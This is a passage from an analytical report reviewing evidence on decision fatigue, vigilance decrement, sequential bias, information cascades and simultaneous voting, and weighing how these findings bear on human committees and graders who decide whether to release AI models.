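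Glöckner's own objection rests on a simulated judge who decides every case correctly but doesn't start one that seems likely to run past the end of the session. Favourable rulings take longer, so they are less likely to fit into the time left. In his example, with five minutes to go, 46 percent of the cases heading for refusal would still fit, but only 12 percent of those heading for approval. Approvals would then fall from 36 percent of all cases to about 13 percent of the cases the judge could still hear. The longer cases go first in the next session, which raises the approval rate after the break. The simulation produced a decline much like the one in the real data without including any fatigue.

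The judge needs only a rough idea of how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. When Glöckner removed even this foresight, the decline disappeared. It returned, still without foresight, when he dropped the last 5 percent of cases in each session, as the original study had, and let consecutive rulings resemble each other slightly.

He also thought the effect was too big for depletion to explain. A fall from 65 to 5 percent is equivalent to a d of 1.96, about six times the effect found even in the 2025 experiment. Real work may be more exhausting than a laboratory task, but that would have to account for a large difference.

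Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) responded in more detail in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. They collected new data from the same parole system and found a "similar, though weaker" pattern, which held when they analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately. They also tested several predictions of Glöckner's explanation and concluded that time planning was unlikely to be the main cause. This makes it more likely that some effect of case order is real. But two of the four researchers also worked on the original study, and a weaker effect in the same courts does not show that fatigue affects judges' decisions in general.

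Meier and colleagues also estimated that each percentage point added to a prisoner's chance of parole reduced the chance of returning to prison by 0.6 percentage points. If that's right, the extra refusals late in a session did not reduce reoffending. The estimate assumes that a prisoner's place in the queue affected later crime only through the ruling.

### Which way would a tired committee lean?

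The parole study doesn't support the specific worry that tired people will release an unsafe model, though people sometimes use it as a general warning about late decisions. The judges' easy option was to keep the prisoner in prison. The closest equivalent at an AI company is to hold the model back, so the direct analogy predicts more false holds. It predicts more false releases only if launching has become the default, and the study provides no evidence on whether it has.

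Later research on courts is also mixed. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) describes one study in which two judges were more lenient later in the day, setting lower bail, and another in which time made a negligible difference to release and bail decisions. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) observe in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* that it is rarely obvious beforehand which way fatigue should push a decision, but easy to explain the result afterwards. Harsher rulings, more lenient rulings and more postponements could all be interpreted as signs of fatigue.

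A release committee also has far fewer cases to get through than a parole board, and can adjourn if its members are exhausted.

The resource theory is therefore in serious doubt, and the parole study is weak support for applying it to release decisions. Long hours of work may still harm judgement. The failed replications mostly tested the effects of a few minutes' effort, which tells us little about someone making a decision at the end of a twelve-hour day. Studies of people doing their ordinary jobs, including clinicians and loan officers, provide better evidence on that question.

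## Decision fatigue among clinicians, analysts and loan officers

Decision fatigue is the proposed shift towards easier or default choices after many effortful decisions. It could exist even if the theory of ego depletion is wrong, because people might take shortcuts simply to avoid effort that has become unpleasant. Researchers usually look for it by using work records to compare professionals' decisions early in a day or shift with their later ones. Many have found a difference, but the most carefully designed study found little or none.

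### Four studies that found a change

Linder and colleagues (2014) examined 21,867 visits to primary care clinics for respiratory infections. Compared with the first hour of a session, the chance of an antibiotic prescription was 26 percent higher by the fourth, according to Fox News. Some of the extra prescriptions were probably mistakes, because the prescribing rate also rose for conditions that shouldn't require antibiotics, from about 30 percent at 1 pm to nearly 35 percent later in the afternoon.

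Persson, Barrafrem and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of decision fatigue on surgeons' clinical decision making*, studied Swedish orthopaedic surgeons, whose patients came in a plausibly random order. The data covered eight surgeons and 848 appointments over 133 shifts. The surgeons scheduled operations for 40.2 percent of the patients they saw early in a shift and 21.7 percent of those they saw near the end, according to Linköping University (2019). (The paper's abstract gives a larger gap, of 33 percentage points, between the first patients and those towards the end.)

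This doesn't show that the late decisions were worse, since the tired surgeons might have been right to operate less. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, make this point about several earlier studies. They studied bank loans because a bank eventually finds out whether the borrower repays.

Baer and Schnall studied 26,501 requests to ease the terms of business loans, decided by 30 credit officers at one bank in March 2016. The officers handled an average of 46 requests a day and approved 40 percent. A typical request had an estimated 36 percent chance of approval before 11 am and 32 percent between 1 and 2 pm. The rate recovered by mid-afternoon and dropped again after 5 pm. An electronic system assigned the requests, so officers couldn't save the hard ones for later.

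If the officers had decided every request as they did before 11 am, they would have approved another 569, and the bank would have collected an estimated $509,023 more from that month's cases. The dollar estimate is less certain than the change in approval rates because it assumes that easing the terms caused borrowers to repay more often. Officers may instead have approved people who seemed more reliable in ways the database didn't record. The estimate also leaves out what the bank gives up by easing the terms. Baer and Schnall couldn't see when officers took breaks, so they don't know whether rest caused the afternoon recovery.

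Accuracy is easier to measure in financial forecasting. *Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts* (Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues, 2018) compared 386,924 forecasts of company earnings with the actual results, and scored each analyst against others covering the same company. Analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. With controls for differences between companies and forecasts, accuracy fell by 0.225 standard deviations for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of forecasts. The fall was 0.067 among forecasts issued by the same analyst on the same day. By the smaller estimate, if the logarithm is a natural one, the second forecast of the day was about 0.05 standard deviations less accurate than the first, and the fifth about 0.11.

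So most of the apparent effect came from differences between analysts and between days. The remaining effect is estimated from about a third of the forecasts, because analysts issued only one forecast on most days.

The analysts also took more shortcuts. From the first forecast of the day to the second, the share of forecasts that moved towards the consensus rose by 2.3 percentage points, and the share that repeated the analyst's previous forecast rose by 6.4. But analysts choose the order of their work. They tended to start with smaller companies that fewer people followed, and Hirshleifer and colleagues couldn't rule out that they started with the companies they had the best information about.

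### A test planned in advance

Researchers can measure tiredness by the clock, by the number of cases or by the time since a break. Andersson and colleagues argue that much of the evidence is unreliable because researchers can choose among such measures and easily explain any result afterwards. Two of the four researchers, Emil Persson and Gustav Tinghög, had worked on the surgeon study. The team published its new test as a registered report, so a journal accepted the predictions and methods before the team had access to the data.

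The data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses at a Swedish medical advice line in the autumns of 2021 and 2022. Nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care, from 0 (wait) to 4 (immediately). They take about 21 calls in a typical shift of six to eight hours, and half of the calls last less than seven minutes. Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would do two things more often:

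- give the rating they most commonly gave for that type of complaint;
- rate calls as more urgent, because sending someone to a doctor is a safe choice and saves asking more questions.

Their main test compared nurses whose shifts overlapped between 1 and 5 pm, when nurses nearing the end of a morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just started. The morning nurses had been at work for an average of 6.5 hours and had taken 25.6 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and 4.2 calls for the afternoon nurses. Both groups took calls from the same queue at the same time of day, so their callers should have been similar. Most nurses worked both kinds of shift on different days, so the two groups probably did not differ much in skill.

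The other test compared calls just before and just after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes during busy periods. It included only breaks where the nurse had taken at least five calls on each side, with no more than five minutes between calls.

| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect of fatigue (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or early in shift | Nurse's usual rating | Odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
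| Late or early in shift | Urgency | d = 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) | 22 |
| Before or after a break | Nurse's usual rating | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
| Before or after a break | Urgency | d = −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 |

A Bayes factor of 22 means that the data were 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. All four results favoured no effect, and the estimates around breaks were in the opposite direction to what decision fatigue predicts.

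The Bayes factors overstate the evidence for no effect. They depend on the effect sizes assumed under the rival hypothesis, and Andersson and colleagues' stated assumptions allowed for effects far larger than a five-point scale permits. If the true effect is small, allowing for such large effects counts against the rival hypothesis. They designed the study to detect a d of 0.2. A rough recalculation from their published estimates, with the assumptions scaled to that size, makes the urgency result between shifts about neutral, but the break results still favour no effect by about ten to one or more.

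The intervals are a better guide. They are consistent with a small effect on urgency late in a shift, up to about 0.1 standard deviations, but not with one of 0.2, which is half the size of the effect among the surgeons. The best estimate, 0.05, is equivalent to rating one call in fourteen a step higher.

Nurses did give higher ratings later in the day, which a researcher could easily have mistaken for decision fatigue. The pattern appeared in pilot data from 2019 and 2020 and again in the new data, where nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8 percent of calls at around 8 am, 19.3 percent at around 6 pm and 21.1 percent at around midnight. Different people may call at different hours, however, and someone who calls in the evening may have no primary care clinic open to go to. When tired and fresh nurses took calls from the same queue, the difference in their ratings nearly disappeared.

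This problem could also affect the antibiotic study, because patients seen at the end of a session may differ from those seen at the beginning. It is less of a worry for the loan study, where the system assigned cases automatically and the time of a decision was a poor predictor of whether the borrower would repay.

Andersson and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They studied one organisation, whose nurses use a decision-support system, and training or guidelines may matter elsewhere. They didn't measure how tired the nurses felt. They had to infer shifts and breaks from gaps between calls, so some "breaks" may have been paperwork. They don't rule out a weaker effect, or one that appears only in certain settings.

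The researchers tested whether the ratings changed in a particular direction but not whether they were correct, which also limits how well the findings apply to release decisions. If tired nurses overrated some calls and underrated others, the average could stay the same while the decisions got worse. The test of usual ratings would detect only some of these errors.

### Why counting studies doesn't settle it

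*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) found 82 relevant publications, 72 of them quantitative. Forty-five percent of the quantitative tests of decision fatigue gave significant evidence for it.

Chance alone is a poor explanation for 45 percent of tests being significant, because only about 5 percent should be significant at the usual level if fatigue had no effect and the studies were free of bias. But two very different situations could produce that figure, so it doesn't show that the evidence is evenly split. Fatigue might always have an effect, with each study having only a 45 percent chance of detecting it. Or it might never have one, and the significant results might come from selective publication, flexible analysis and differences between morning and afternoon patients. A large study would detect such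 differences very reliably, as the advice line's time-of-day figures suggest.

Counting also gives tiny and large effects the same weight. A pooled estimate would be more informative, but only if the studies measured the same thing. Maier and colleagues found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently. Another review, *Clinical decision fatigue* (2025), found that only one of 25 empirical papers measured decision fatigue in doctors directly, while the rest inferred it from something else.

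Studies of similar jobs have produced conflicting results. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes an earlier study in which helpline nurses made more cautious decisions the longer they had gone without a break. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* reports no time pattern in antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections, but the doctors granted less sick leave and made more emergency referrals towards the end of the day. In a 2016 study described in the medical journal CMAJ, doctors performing colonoscopies were no more likely to miss abnormalities later in the day. However, *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects With a Pragmatic Framework* (Soukup, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which endoscopy quality fell over successive procedures.

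The shift-overlap test deserves more weight than most of these studies because it removes the most obvious alternative explanation, but it is a single study of one job. The evidence makes a large, general effect unlikely, though smaller effects in some kinds of work remain plausible.

### Too much to do at once

Someone who makes poor decisions at the end of a busy day may be worn out by earlier work, or may just have too much to do at that moment. Fatigue and workload are easy to confuse because both often increase as the day goes on.

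Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking versus Doing*, separated them using two years of records from a hospital emergency department in San Francisco. They predicted how demanding each patient would be from information available on arrival, such as vital signs and the main complaint, then added up the predicted demands of a doctor's other patients over the previous 90 minutes. They controlled for the time of day, how far into the shift the doctor was, and the doctor's workload earlier in the shift. Patients arrived unpredictably and their assignment to doctors was close to random, so the same doctor treated similar patients under very different loads.

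Doctors ordered more tests when they had more to handle, but chose them less carefully. In their busiest periods, they ordered 19 percent more of the common tests and 16 percent fewer of the rare ones than in their least busy periods (the lowest fifth). Their first set of tests was also less informative about the final diagnosis. Medication orders, which require less thought, didn't change.

Doctors were also 28 percent more likely to admit a patient to hospital when their workload was in its highest tenth than when it was in its lowest. The additional patients were healthier than those they usually admitted, and the rate of return to hospital within 30 days didn't change. Handel and colleagues think doctors became more risk-averse because they were less sure of their diagnoses.

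These effects don't depend on being tired from earlier work, and they go in a different direction from some findings about fatigue. *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making* reports that 20 outpatient doctors tended to order fewer tests at the end of the day, and suggests fatigue as a possible cause. If ordering fewer tests and ordering more can both be signs of mental strain, a change in the number of tests is weak evidence about the cause.

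An executive who is handling a security incident and two other launches could therefore make a poor release decision even at nine in the morning. A break beforehand would help less than handing the other work to someone else. An overloaded testing team might likewise rerun its standard tests because that is easier than designing one for the specific risk that worries them. The reruns would add little evidence because they would share the same blind spots. This idea about testers is only an extrapolation from emergency medicine, but a company could check it by comparing the tests its staff choose in busy and quiet periods.

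### Which option is the default?

As with the parole study, the prediction for a release committee depends on which option is the default, and researchers have identified the default in different ways.

Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, studied 262,456 consultations with Australian family doctors. They predicted that tired doctors would prescribe more of the drugs that doctors already overprescribe, because writing a prescription is easier than explaining an alternative to a patient who wants the drug. They also predicted that tired doctors would prescribe preventive drugs such as statins less often, because the doctor may have to review old test results and persuade the patient.

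The predictions were partly right. With 15 more patients in the day, the odds of prescribing an antibiotic rose by 8.7 percent, while the odds for statins fell by about a fifth and those for osteoporosis drugs by a quarter. The odds for opioids didn't change significantly. The odds for benzodiazepines (sedatives) fell, contrary to the prediction, but this result wasn't replicated in data from an earlier period. Maier and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age and other factors, but not for the reason for the visit. People with a sudden illness might have come later in the day than people attending a routine review, which would produce much the same pattern.

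Across the field studies and the parole study, the supposedly tired choice takes several forms:

| Decision-makers | Choice that became more common | Why it might be easier |
|---|---|---|
| Parole judges | Refusing the request | It keeps the prisoner's situation as it is |
| Family doctors | Prescribing an antibiotic | It avoids explaining an alternative |
| Family doctors | Not prescribing a statin | It avoids having to persuade the patient |
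| Surgeons | Not operating | It avoids a big decision |
| Loan officers | Rejecting the request | They reject most requests |
| Financial analysts | Staying near an existing forecast | It requires less new analysis |

These explanations imply different defaults at a release gate. Baer and Schnall treated rejection as the default because it was the more common decision. By that standard, if a company approves most of the models that reach its final gate, the default is to release. But if the default is to leave things as they are, as in the parole study, then the default at the gate is to hold the model back.

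If the default is whichever option takes the least effort, it depends on the company's procedures. Approving a model may take only a signature on a finished file, while a hold may require more tests, a new schedule and a difficult conversation with the people who built it. In a company that demands a detailed written justification for every release, postponing could be easier. A decider who wants to avoid blame might also go either way, depending on whether they think they are more likely to be blamed for harm from the model or for a missed launch.

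Anyone testing for decision fatigue at a release gate would have to record, before the meeting, which option would mean less work for the people deciding.

Tired analysts stayed closer to existing opinions, including their own. A tired committee might likewise accept whatever its advisers recommended, whether release or hold was the default. This would do no harm when the recommendation was sound, but the committee would be less likely to notice when it wasn't. The change among analysts was small, and a committee usually has members who can object, so this is a reason to look for the effect more than to assume it.

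### From many short cases to one large one

Most of the people in these studies worked alone on short cases. The closest parallel to a release committee is probably the cancer team meeting, where surgeons, radiologists, pathologists, oncologists and nurses discuss a patient's records and agree on a treatment. According to Soukup and colleagues' review, these meetings can last up to five hours, and many patients get less than two minutes of discussion.

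The review cites two studies, one of urology teams and one of breast cancer teams, that found better decision-making in cases at the start of a meeting. Two of the reviewers, Benjamin Lamb and Tayana Soukup, each led one of the studies. These findings are more relevant than most because they concern the quality of a group's decision-making, not just how often it chose one option. They suggest that several experts in the room may not be enough to protect the later cases.

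But they don't show that fatigue was the cause. A team might discuss the cases with the best information first, or some of its specialists might leave as the meeting goes on. Soukup and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and their explanation relies partly on ego depletion. They propose remedies such as short breaks, food and mental exercises. Breaks are easy enough to be worth trying without strong evidence, but it would be unwise to rely on them to make a five-hour meeting safe.

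Unlike a cancer team, a release committee also has one large decision to make, and it can spread that decision over several days. A nurse with a queue of callers has much less control over the pace. These differences should make decision fatigue weaker at a release gate than in the field studies, though nobody has measured by how much.

But one large decision usually contains many smaller ones. A committee might discuss a model's cyber capabilities for an hour, then its biological ones, then its tendency to deceive, and reach the last topic when everyone wants to leave. The cancer studies are most relevant here. If the committee always took the topics in the same order, the last one would get the least attention every time. It could change the order between meetings, or start with the topic it is least sure about.

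The field studies also apply quite directly to people earlier in the pipeline. Someone who grades hundreds of a model's answers for signs of danger has a job much like that of the advice-line nurses, with many short judgements and clear categories. The shift-overlap result is mildly reassuring about such work. It suggests that several hours of grading needn't change a grader's standards much, although it doesn't show that the grader makes no more mistakes. (Research on reading mammograms, which a later section covers, deals with the related problem of spotting rare signs in a long run of cases.)

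### Sleep loss

People who work long hours for weeks before a launch may also be short of sleep. This differs from decision fatigue because lack of sleep can impair someone before the first decision of the day. Soukup and colleagues also separate the two, describing the link between sleep deprivation, excessive hours and patient harm as widely recognised, while the effects of long, intense tasks within working hours have received much less attention.

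Severe fatigue can impair skilled people. *Decision Fatigue in the Attending Surgeon* cites research by Kahol and colleagues, who found that fatigue impaired surgeons' mental and physical skills about as much as alcohol intoxication. Gerdes and colleagues found that experience reduced the effects of fatigue on surgeons but didn't eliminate them. Judging a safety file is a different task from operating, so the size of these effects may not carry over, but fatigue probably impairs careful reading too.

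The null result among the Swedish nurses provides little reassurance about sleep loss. Andersson and colleagues compared nurses, most of whom worked both shifts, at nearly the same time of day to keep differences in sleepiness from distorting the result. They therefore did not test what happens when everyone is short of sleep.

Moving a release meeting to the morning won't help someone who has slept badly for a month. The company would have to limit working hours in the weeks before the decision, or bring in people who hadn't worked on the launch.

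## How earlier cases and earlier reviewers influence a verdict

Sequential review can mean one person judging many cases in turn, or several people judging the same case in turn. Even a rested reviewer may be influenced by the previous case in the first arrangement, or know what a colleague has already concluded in the second. The evidence on the first comes mainly from screening, courts and lending, and gives little support to the idea that the last case gets the worst judgement. The second arrangement is more relevant to AI releases.

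### Searching for rare signs of danger

The vigilance decrement is a decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they monitor for them. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the Second World War, when radar operators got worse at spotting aircraft and submarines 30 to 45 minutes into a shift. The psychologist N. H. Mackworth then had air force observers spend two hours watching a clock hand for moments when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour.

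If people who read mammograms (breast X-rays) have the same problem, the order of cases should matter. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, normally in the same order, so both would be least alert for the same women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested whether it helped to have the two readers work through each batch in opposite directions. The trial randomised 37,724 batches, covering 1.2 million women and 360 readers.

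Having readers work in opposite orders did not meaningfully change how often they found cancer. They found it in 0.88 percent of women, compared with 0.87 percent when they worked in the same order, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (95 percent interval −0.02 to 0.04). The team had planned the trial around a gain of one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 points, and the result rules out a gain that large.

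The likely reason is that there was no decline to correct, since a reader was about as likely to find a cancer in the fortieth case as in the first. But readers became less willing to recall women for further tests, recalling 6.4 percent at the start of a batch and 4.6 percent by the fortieth case.

A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for attention to fail. In 2024, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore used the trial's data to follow readers through as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break, more than two hours' work for most of them. They also counted cancers that came to light within three years of the screening, some of which the readers would have missed. The share of cancers detected stayed steady, while the recall rate fell from 4.7 to 3.2 percent and the average time per case from 74 to 55 seconds. Readers therefore raised fewer false alarms, apparently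 without missing more cancers. The pattern held whichever end of the batch they started from, so differences between the women at each end don't explain it.

The researchers attribute this to readers gradually requiring stronger signs of cancer before recalling anyone. Whether that does harm depends on how strict readers were to begin with. English readers started out recalling women on slight evidence, so they could recall fewer without doing much harm. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a Norwegian study of 610,104 women in which false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000 over the first 100 cases, but cancers found also fell, by 0.2 per 1,000. That is one fewer cancer found for every 50 false alarms avoided, which would be a bad trade if missing a cancer is more than 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

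Someone checking hundreds of a model's answers for dangerous ones might also flag fewer as the session goes on. Fewer flags would make release more likely, but the change would be an improvement if most of the early flags were mistakes. A company could test whether graders miss more dangerous answers over time by planting known ones at random points in the queue, much as airports add simulated weapons to the images that baggage screeners see. It should also let graders set their own pace, as mammogram readers can. In one airport study, detection got worse over time when the bags came quickly.

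### When one decision affects the next

People's last decision may also affect their next one. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for this effect among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that after a run of heads, tails is due. A judge who has just granted asylum might likewise expect the next claim to be weak, and could deny it for that reason if the evidence is unclear.

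If cases arrive in random order and people judge them on their merits, one decision shouldn't predict the next. But in all three jobs, a "yes" was less likely after a "yes" than after a "no". A "yes" means granting asylum, approving a loan or calling a strike. The table gives the main estimates from Chen and colleagues (2015).

| Decision-makers | Situation | Change in the chance of a "yes" after a "yes" |
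|---|---|---|
| US asylum judges | All consecutive decisions | −0.5 points |
| US asylum judges | Same day, same type of case, excluding judges who nearly always rule one way | −3.3 points |
| Loan officers in India | Same payment for every approval, good or bad | −8.1 points |
| Loan officers in India | Moderate payment for accuracy | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Baseball umpires | All consecutive calls | −1.5 points |
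| Baseball umpires | Pitches near the edge of the strike zone | −3.5 points |

The asylum effect is small but serious for the people affected. Judges grant about 30 percent of claims, so a change of 3.3 points implies that the previous ruling alone reversed one or two decisions in a hundred. Nobody can tell which of those rulings were wrong. Umpires' wrong calls can be identified because cameras record where each pitch went. The effect on umpires was only about 0.2 points for obvious pitches.

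In an experiment, the loan officers reviewed six old applications per session in random order. Chen and colleagues found no clear effect of one decision on the next when officers earned more for accurate decisions. Each session contained four good loans and two bad ones, so a good loan did make the next one less likely to be good. The officers weren't told this, and if they had worked it out, those paid more for accuracy should have alternated the most between approving and rejecting.

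Chen and colleagues can't completely rule out another explanation, that an ordinary case looks poor after an excellent one. Under either explanation, a release committee that had just refused one model would be more inclined to approve the next, and a committee that had just approved one would be more inclined to refuse the next. Another reason this would be a mistake is that successive models from one company aren't independent. If the last model had a hidden flaw, a new one trained in a similar way may well share it.

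The effect should be weak at a release gate, though. It was strongest for similar cases decided close together, and weaker among loan officers who spent longer on a file. A committee usually has weeks between models and far more evidence on each than an umpire has on a pitch. The effect probably matters most, if at all, for models close to the release threshold.

### Why a third reviewer might ignore a doubt

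When several reviewers judge the same case in turn, correct reasoning can lead one of them to the wrong verdict. Take the earlier example, in which one model in five is unsafe and the company should release a model only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 4.8 percent. Suppose each reviewer reads the evidence correctly nine times in ten, their mistakes are independent, and each sees the earlier votes but not the reasons for them.

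1. Anna finds no problem. For her, the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 20 to 2.7 percent, so she votes to release it.
2. Ben also finds no problem and votes for release. If he had found one, his reading and Anna's would have cancelled out, the chance would have returned to 20 percent, and he would have voted to hold. His vote therefore reveals that he found nothing.
3. Chloe does find a problem. But she has one worrying reading against two clean ones, which puts the chance at 2.7 percent. She sensibly votes for release.

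Now suppose a fourth reviewer, David, also finds a problem. Chloe would have voted for release whatever she found, so he learns nothing from her vote. He is in the same position she was, makes the same calculation and votes for release. Yet the four reviewers have two clean readings and two worrying ones, which together put the chance at 20 percent, and they would have held the model if they had shared their readings.

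Economists call this an information cascade, in which each person's best choice no longer depends on what that person privately knows. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of work on the idea. In its basic model, people who can see each other's evidence eventually settle on the right choice, but people who see only each other's actions may settle on the wrong one, even though everyone is rational. Cascades are also fragile, since a little new information can change everyone's behaviour.

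A cascade can also hold back a safe model. If Anna had found a problem and voted to hold, a clean reading from Ben would only have brought the chance that the model was unsafe back to 20 percent. He and everyone after him would also have voted to hold. In a long chain with these numbers, reviewers would end up holding about 11 percent of the safe models and releasing about 1 percent of the unsafe ones. The strict threshold causes this asymmetry, because one alarm is enough to start a run of holds, while a run of approvals takes two clean readings. So there is no general reason to expect seeing earlier verdicts to make late reviewers too lenient.

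### Do second readers copy the first?

Some English mammogram screening centres hide the first reader's verdict from the second, which allows a direct test of the first reader's influence. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared hiding the verdict with showing it across 1.1 million women. Among women attending their first screening, when the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second agreed 74.7 percent of the time if the verdict was visible and 69.8 percent if it was hidden. When the first reader had cleared her, the second wanted to recall her 2.3 percent of the time, whether or not the verdict was visible.

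Readers therefore seem to have adopted some earlier warnings but not earlier all-clears. This counts against the worry that earlier passes make later reviewers less careful, at least for experts who look at the evidence themselves. Warnings may be more persuasive because they prompt readers to look again for something specific.

Copying alarms also has a downside. At these centres, a third reader or a group settles disagreements, so a mistaken alarm can bypass that check if the second reader goes along with it. After disagreements were settled, centres recalled 4.16 percent of women when the second reader could see the first verdict and 3.96 percent when they couldn't. Of the women recalled, 20.6 and 22.1 percent respectively had cancer. The number of cancers found did not clearly differ.

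Hiding the verdict may not explain all of this, because most centres either always hid it or always showed it, and those that hid it may have more experienced staff. First readers at centres that hid the verdict also recalled fewer women, although they had no earlier verdict to copy. However, recall rates differed similarly at the six centres that used both practices.

In a Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues describe, screening caught 83 percent of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first verdict but only 76 percent when they could. Hiding the verdict also raised false alarms from 2.2 to 2.6 percent of women. The Dutch programme had no third reader and recalled every woman the two readers disagreed about. The effect of independent review therefore seems to depend on how the organisation handles disagreement. A company that held back a model whenever any reviewer objected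 would be closer to the Dutch system, and one that sent objections to an arbiter would be closer to the English one.

### The FDA changes how its experts vote

The FDA asks committees of outside experts for advice on its hardest drug and device applications. Until August 2007, members voted aloud, one after another, and explained their votes in turn. The agency then switched to simultaneous voting, with explanations afterwards, to stop later voters from following earlier ones.

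Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to estimate how often this had happened. They estimated that about half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes went the other way, and that about 9 percent of votes under the old system were cast this way. In a committee of twelve, that is about one vote per question, which could decide a close result, but most experts voted as they would have anyway.

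*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, an analysis of one FDA device panel, appears to show the opposite. It found that members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority under both voting methods. But it left out unanimous votes, where the most complete herding would show up.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. After the change, the share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from about 45 to 26 percent, or to 32 percent after adjusting for differences between the meetings. Discussions before the vote covered a wider range of subjects, which statistically accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from better discussions as well as more independent votes.

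The advice may have improved too. Among drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of 70 from before the change were later withdrawn for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with 5 of 145 from after it. Among those approved without a boxed warning (the FDA's most serious safety warning), 14 of 43 from before the change later received one, compared with 6 of 68 from after it. The committees recommended 67 percent of drugs before the change and 72 percent after, so they hadn't just become stricter.

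These figures probably overstate how effective simultaneous voting is. Every committee switched at once, so there was no control group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period. Older drugs have also had more time for problems to emerge. An analysis that adjusted for that extra time still found far fewer new boxed warnings after the switch, but no clear difference in withdrawals. Unanimity clearly fell, but the evidence that drugs became safer is only suggestive.

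### Leaving the checking to someone else

So far each reviewer has looked at the evidence before voting. But in the worked example, Chloe will vote for release whatever she finds, so if reading the file takes two days, she has no good reason to read it. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people are more inclined to copy others when private information is hard to get. Anyone counting signatures couldn't tell whether Chloe had opened the file before approving.

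Early reviewers can also relax because they expect later reviewers to catch what they miss. Suppose two careful reviewers each catch 80 percent of serious flaws. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 4 percent. If both relax and each catches only 55 percent, together they miss about 20 percent, which is no better than one careful reviewer working alone.

How often this happens is unclear. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers indirect evidence. Under the old FDA system, members could expect to hear others' votes and reasons before voting, so they had less need to ask questions during the discussion. After the change, the share of questions they put to one another rose from 8.0 to 9.9 percent, and they shared speaking time more evenly. This fits the idea that people had been saving themselves effort, but nobody measured effort directly.

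Knowing that someone will check your work might just as easily make you more careful as less. In the English mammogram data, first readers recalled slightly more women when a colleague would see their verdict. Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers may have changed their behaviour because they knew it would be seen, though differences between centres could also explain the result.

### Which arrangement is closer to a release gate?

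Few models reach a release gate, and each passes through several levels of review, so the gate is much more like several people judging one case than like a long queue of cases. The research on long queues applies better to the graders and testers whose results end up in the file.

However, release reviews don't fully match an information cascade. Chloe could infer something from the earlier votes because everyone was answering the same question. At an AI company, one team may assess cyber risks and another biological ones, so the second team can infer little from the first team's approval. Reviewers can also usually read each other's reports, and a cascade is less likely if they do.

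The danger is greatest when reports are reduced to verdicts. A testing team might have serious doubts about one result but conclude that the model is acceptable overall. If the advisory group passes on only that conclusion, executives can't consider the team's doubts alongside those of other reviewers. An executive who reads a one-page summary listing five approvals is in much the same position as David, even if the summary is based on hundreds of pages.

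### Remedies and their costs

A company could ask a second reviewer to assess the evidence without seeing the first verdict. The best case for this comes from cancer screening. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a Dutch study of 99,013 mammograms, found that the first readers' recalls led to the detection of 616 cancers, and that second readers who couldn't see those verdicts added another 82. The second readers also recalled 612 more women, most of whom didn't have cancer.

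At an AI company, the main difficulty would be finding expert time. Reading a mammogram takes about a minute, but reviewing a model's safety file could take days or weeks, and few people may be qualified to do it. The company should probably start with the risk closest to the threshold. It should hide only the first reviewer's verdict from the second, who needs all the evidence, including failed runs. It would also have to decide beforehand what happens when the two reviewers disagree. If both rely on the same flawed tests, working separately won't stop them from missing the same problems.

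An easier option is for committee members to write down their own judgements before they discuss the model. Ideally, each member would estimate the probability that the model is unsafe and give their main reason for doubt, based only on their own reading. David would then have learned from Chloe's note that she had found a problem, and together they would have had enough reason to hold the model. Any later investigator could also use the notes to see what the members thought before the launch discussion.

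The evidence for written judgements is indirect because it comes mostly from the theory of cascades. Writing a judgement takes little time if members were going to read the file anyway, though that may be a large assumption. Members might also become attached to what they have written. The chair could reduce this by asking for a second estimate after the discussion and keeping both.

Simultaneous votes take almost no extra effort. They produce more split results, so a company needs to know how it will handle a seven-to-five vote. They also stop members from learning from the reasons others give while voting, so members have to discuss the case thoroughly first. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* recommends sharing information freely but keeping judgements private until everyone has voted.

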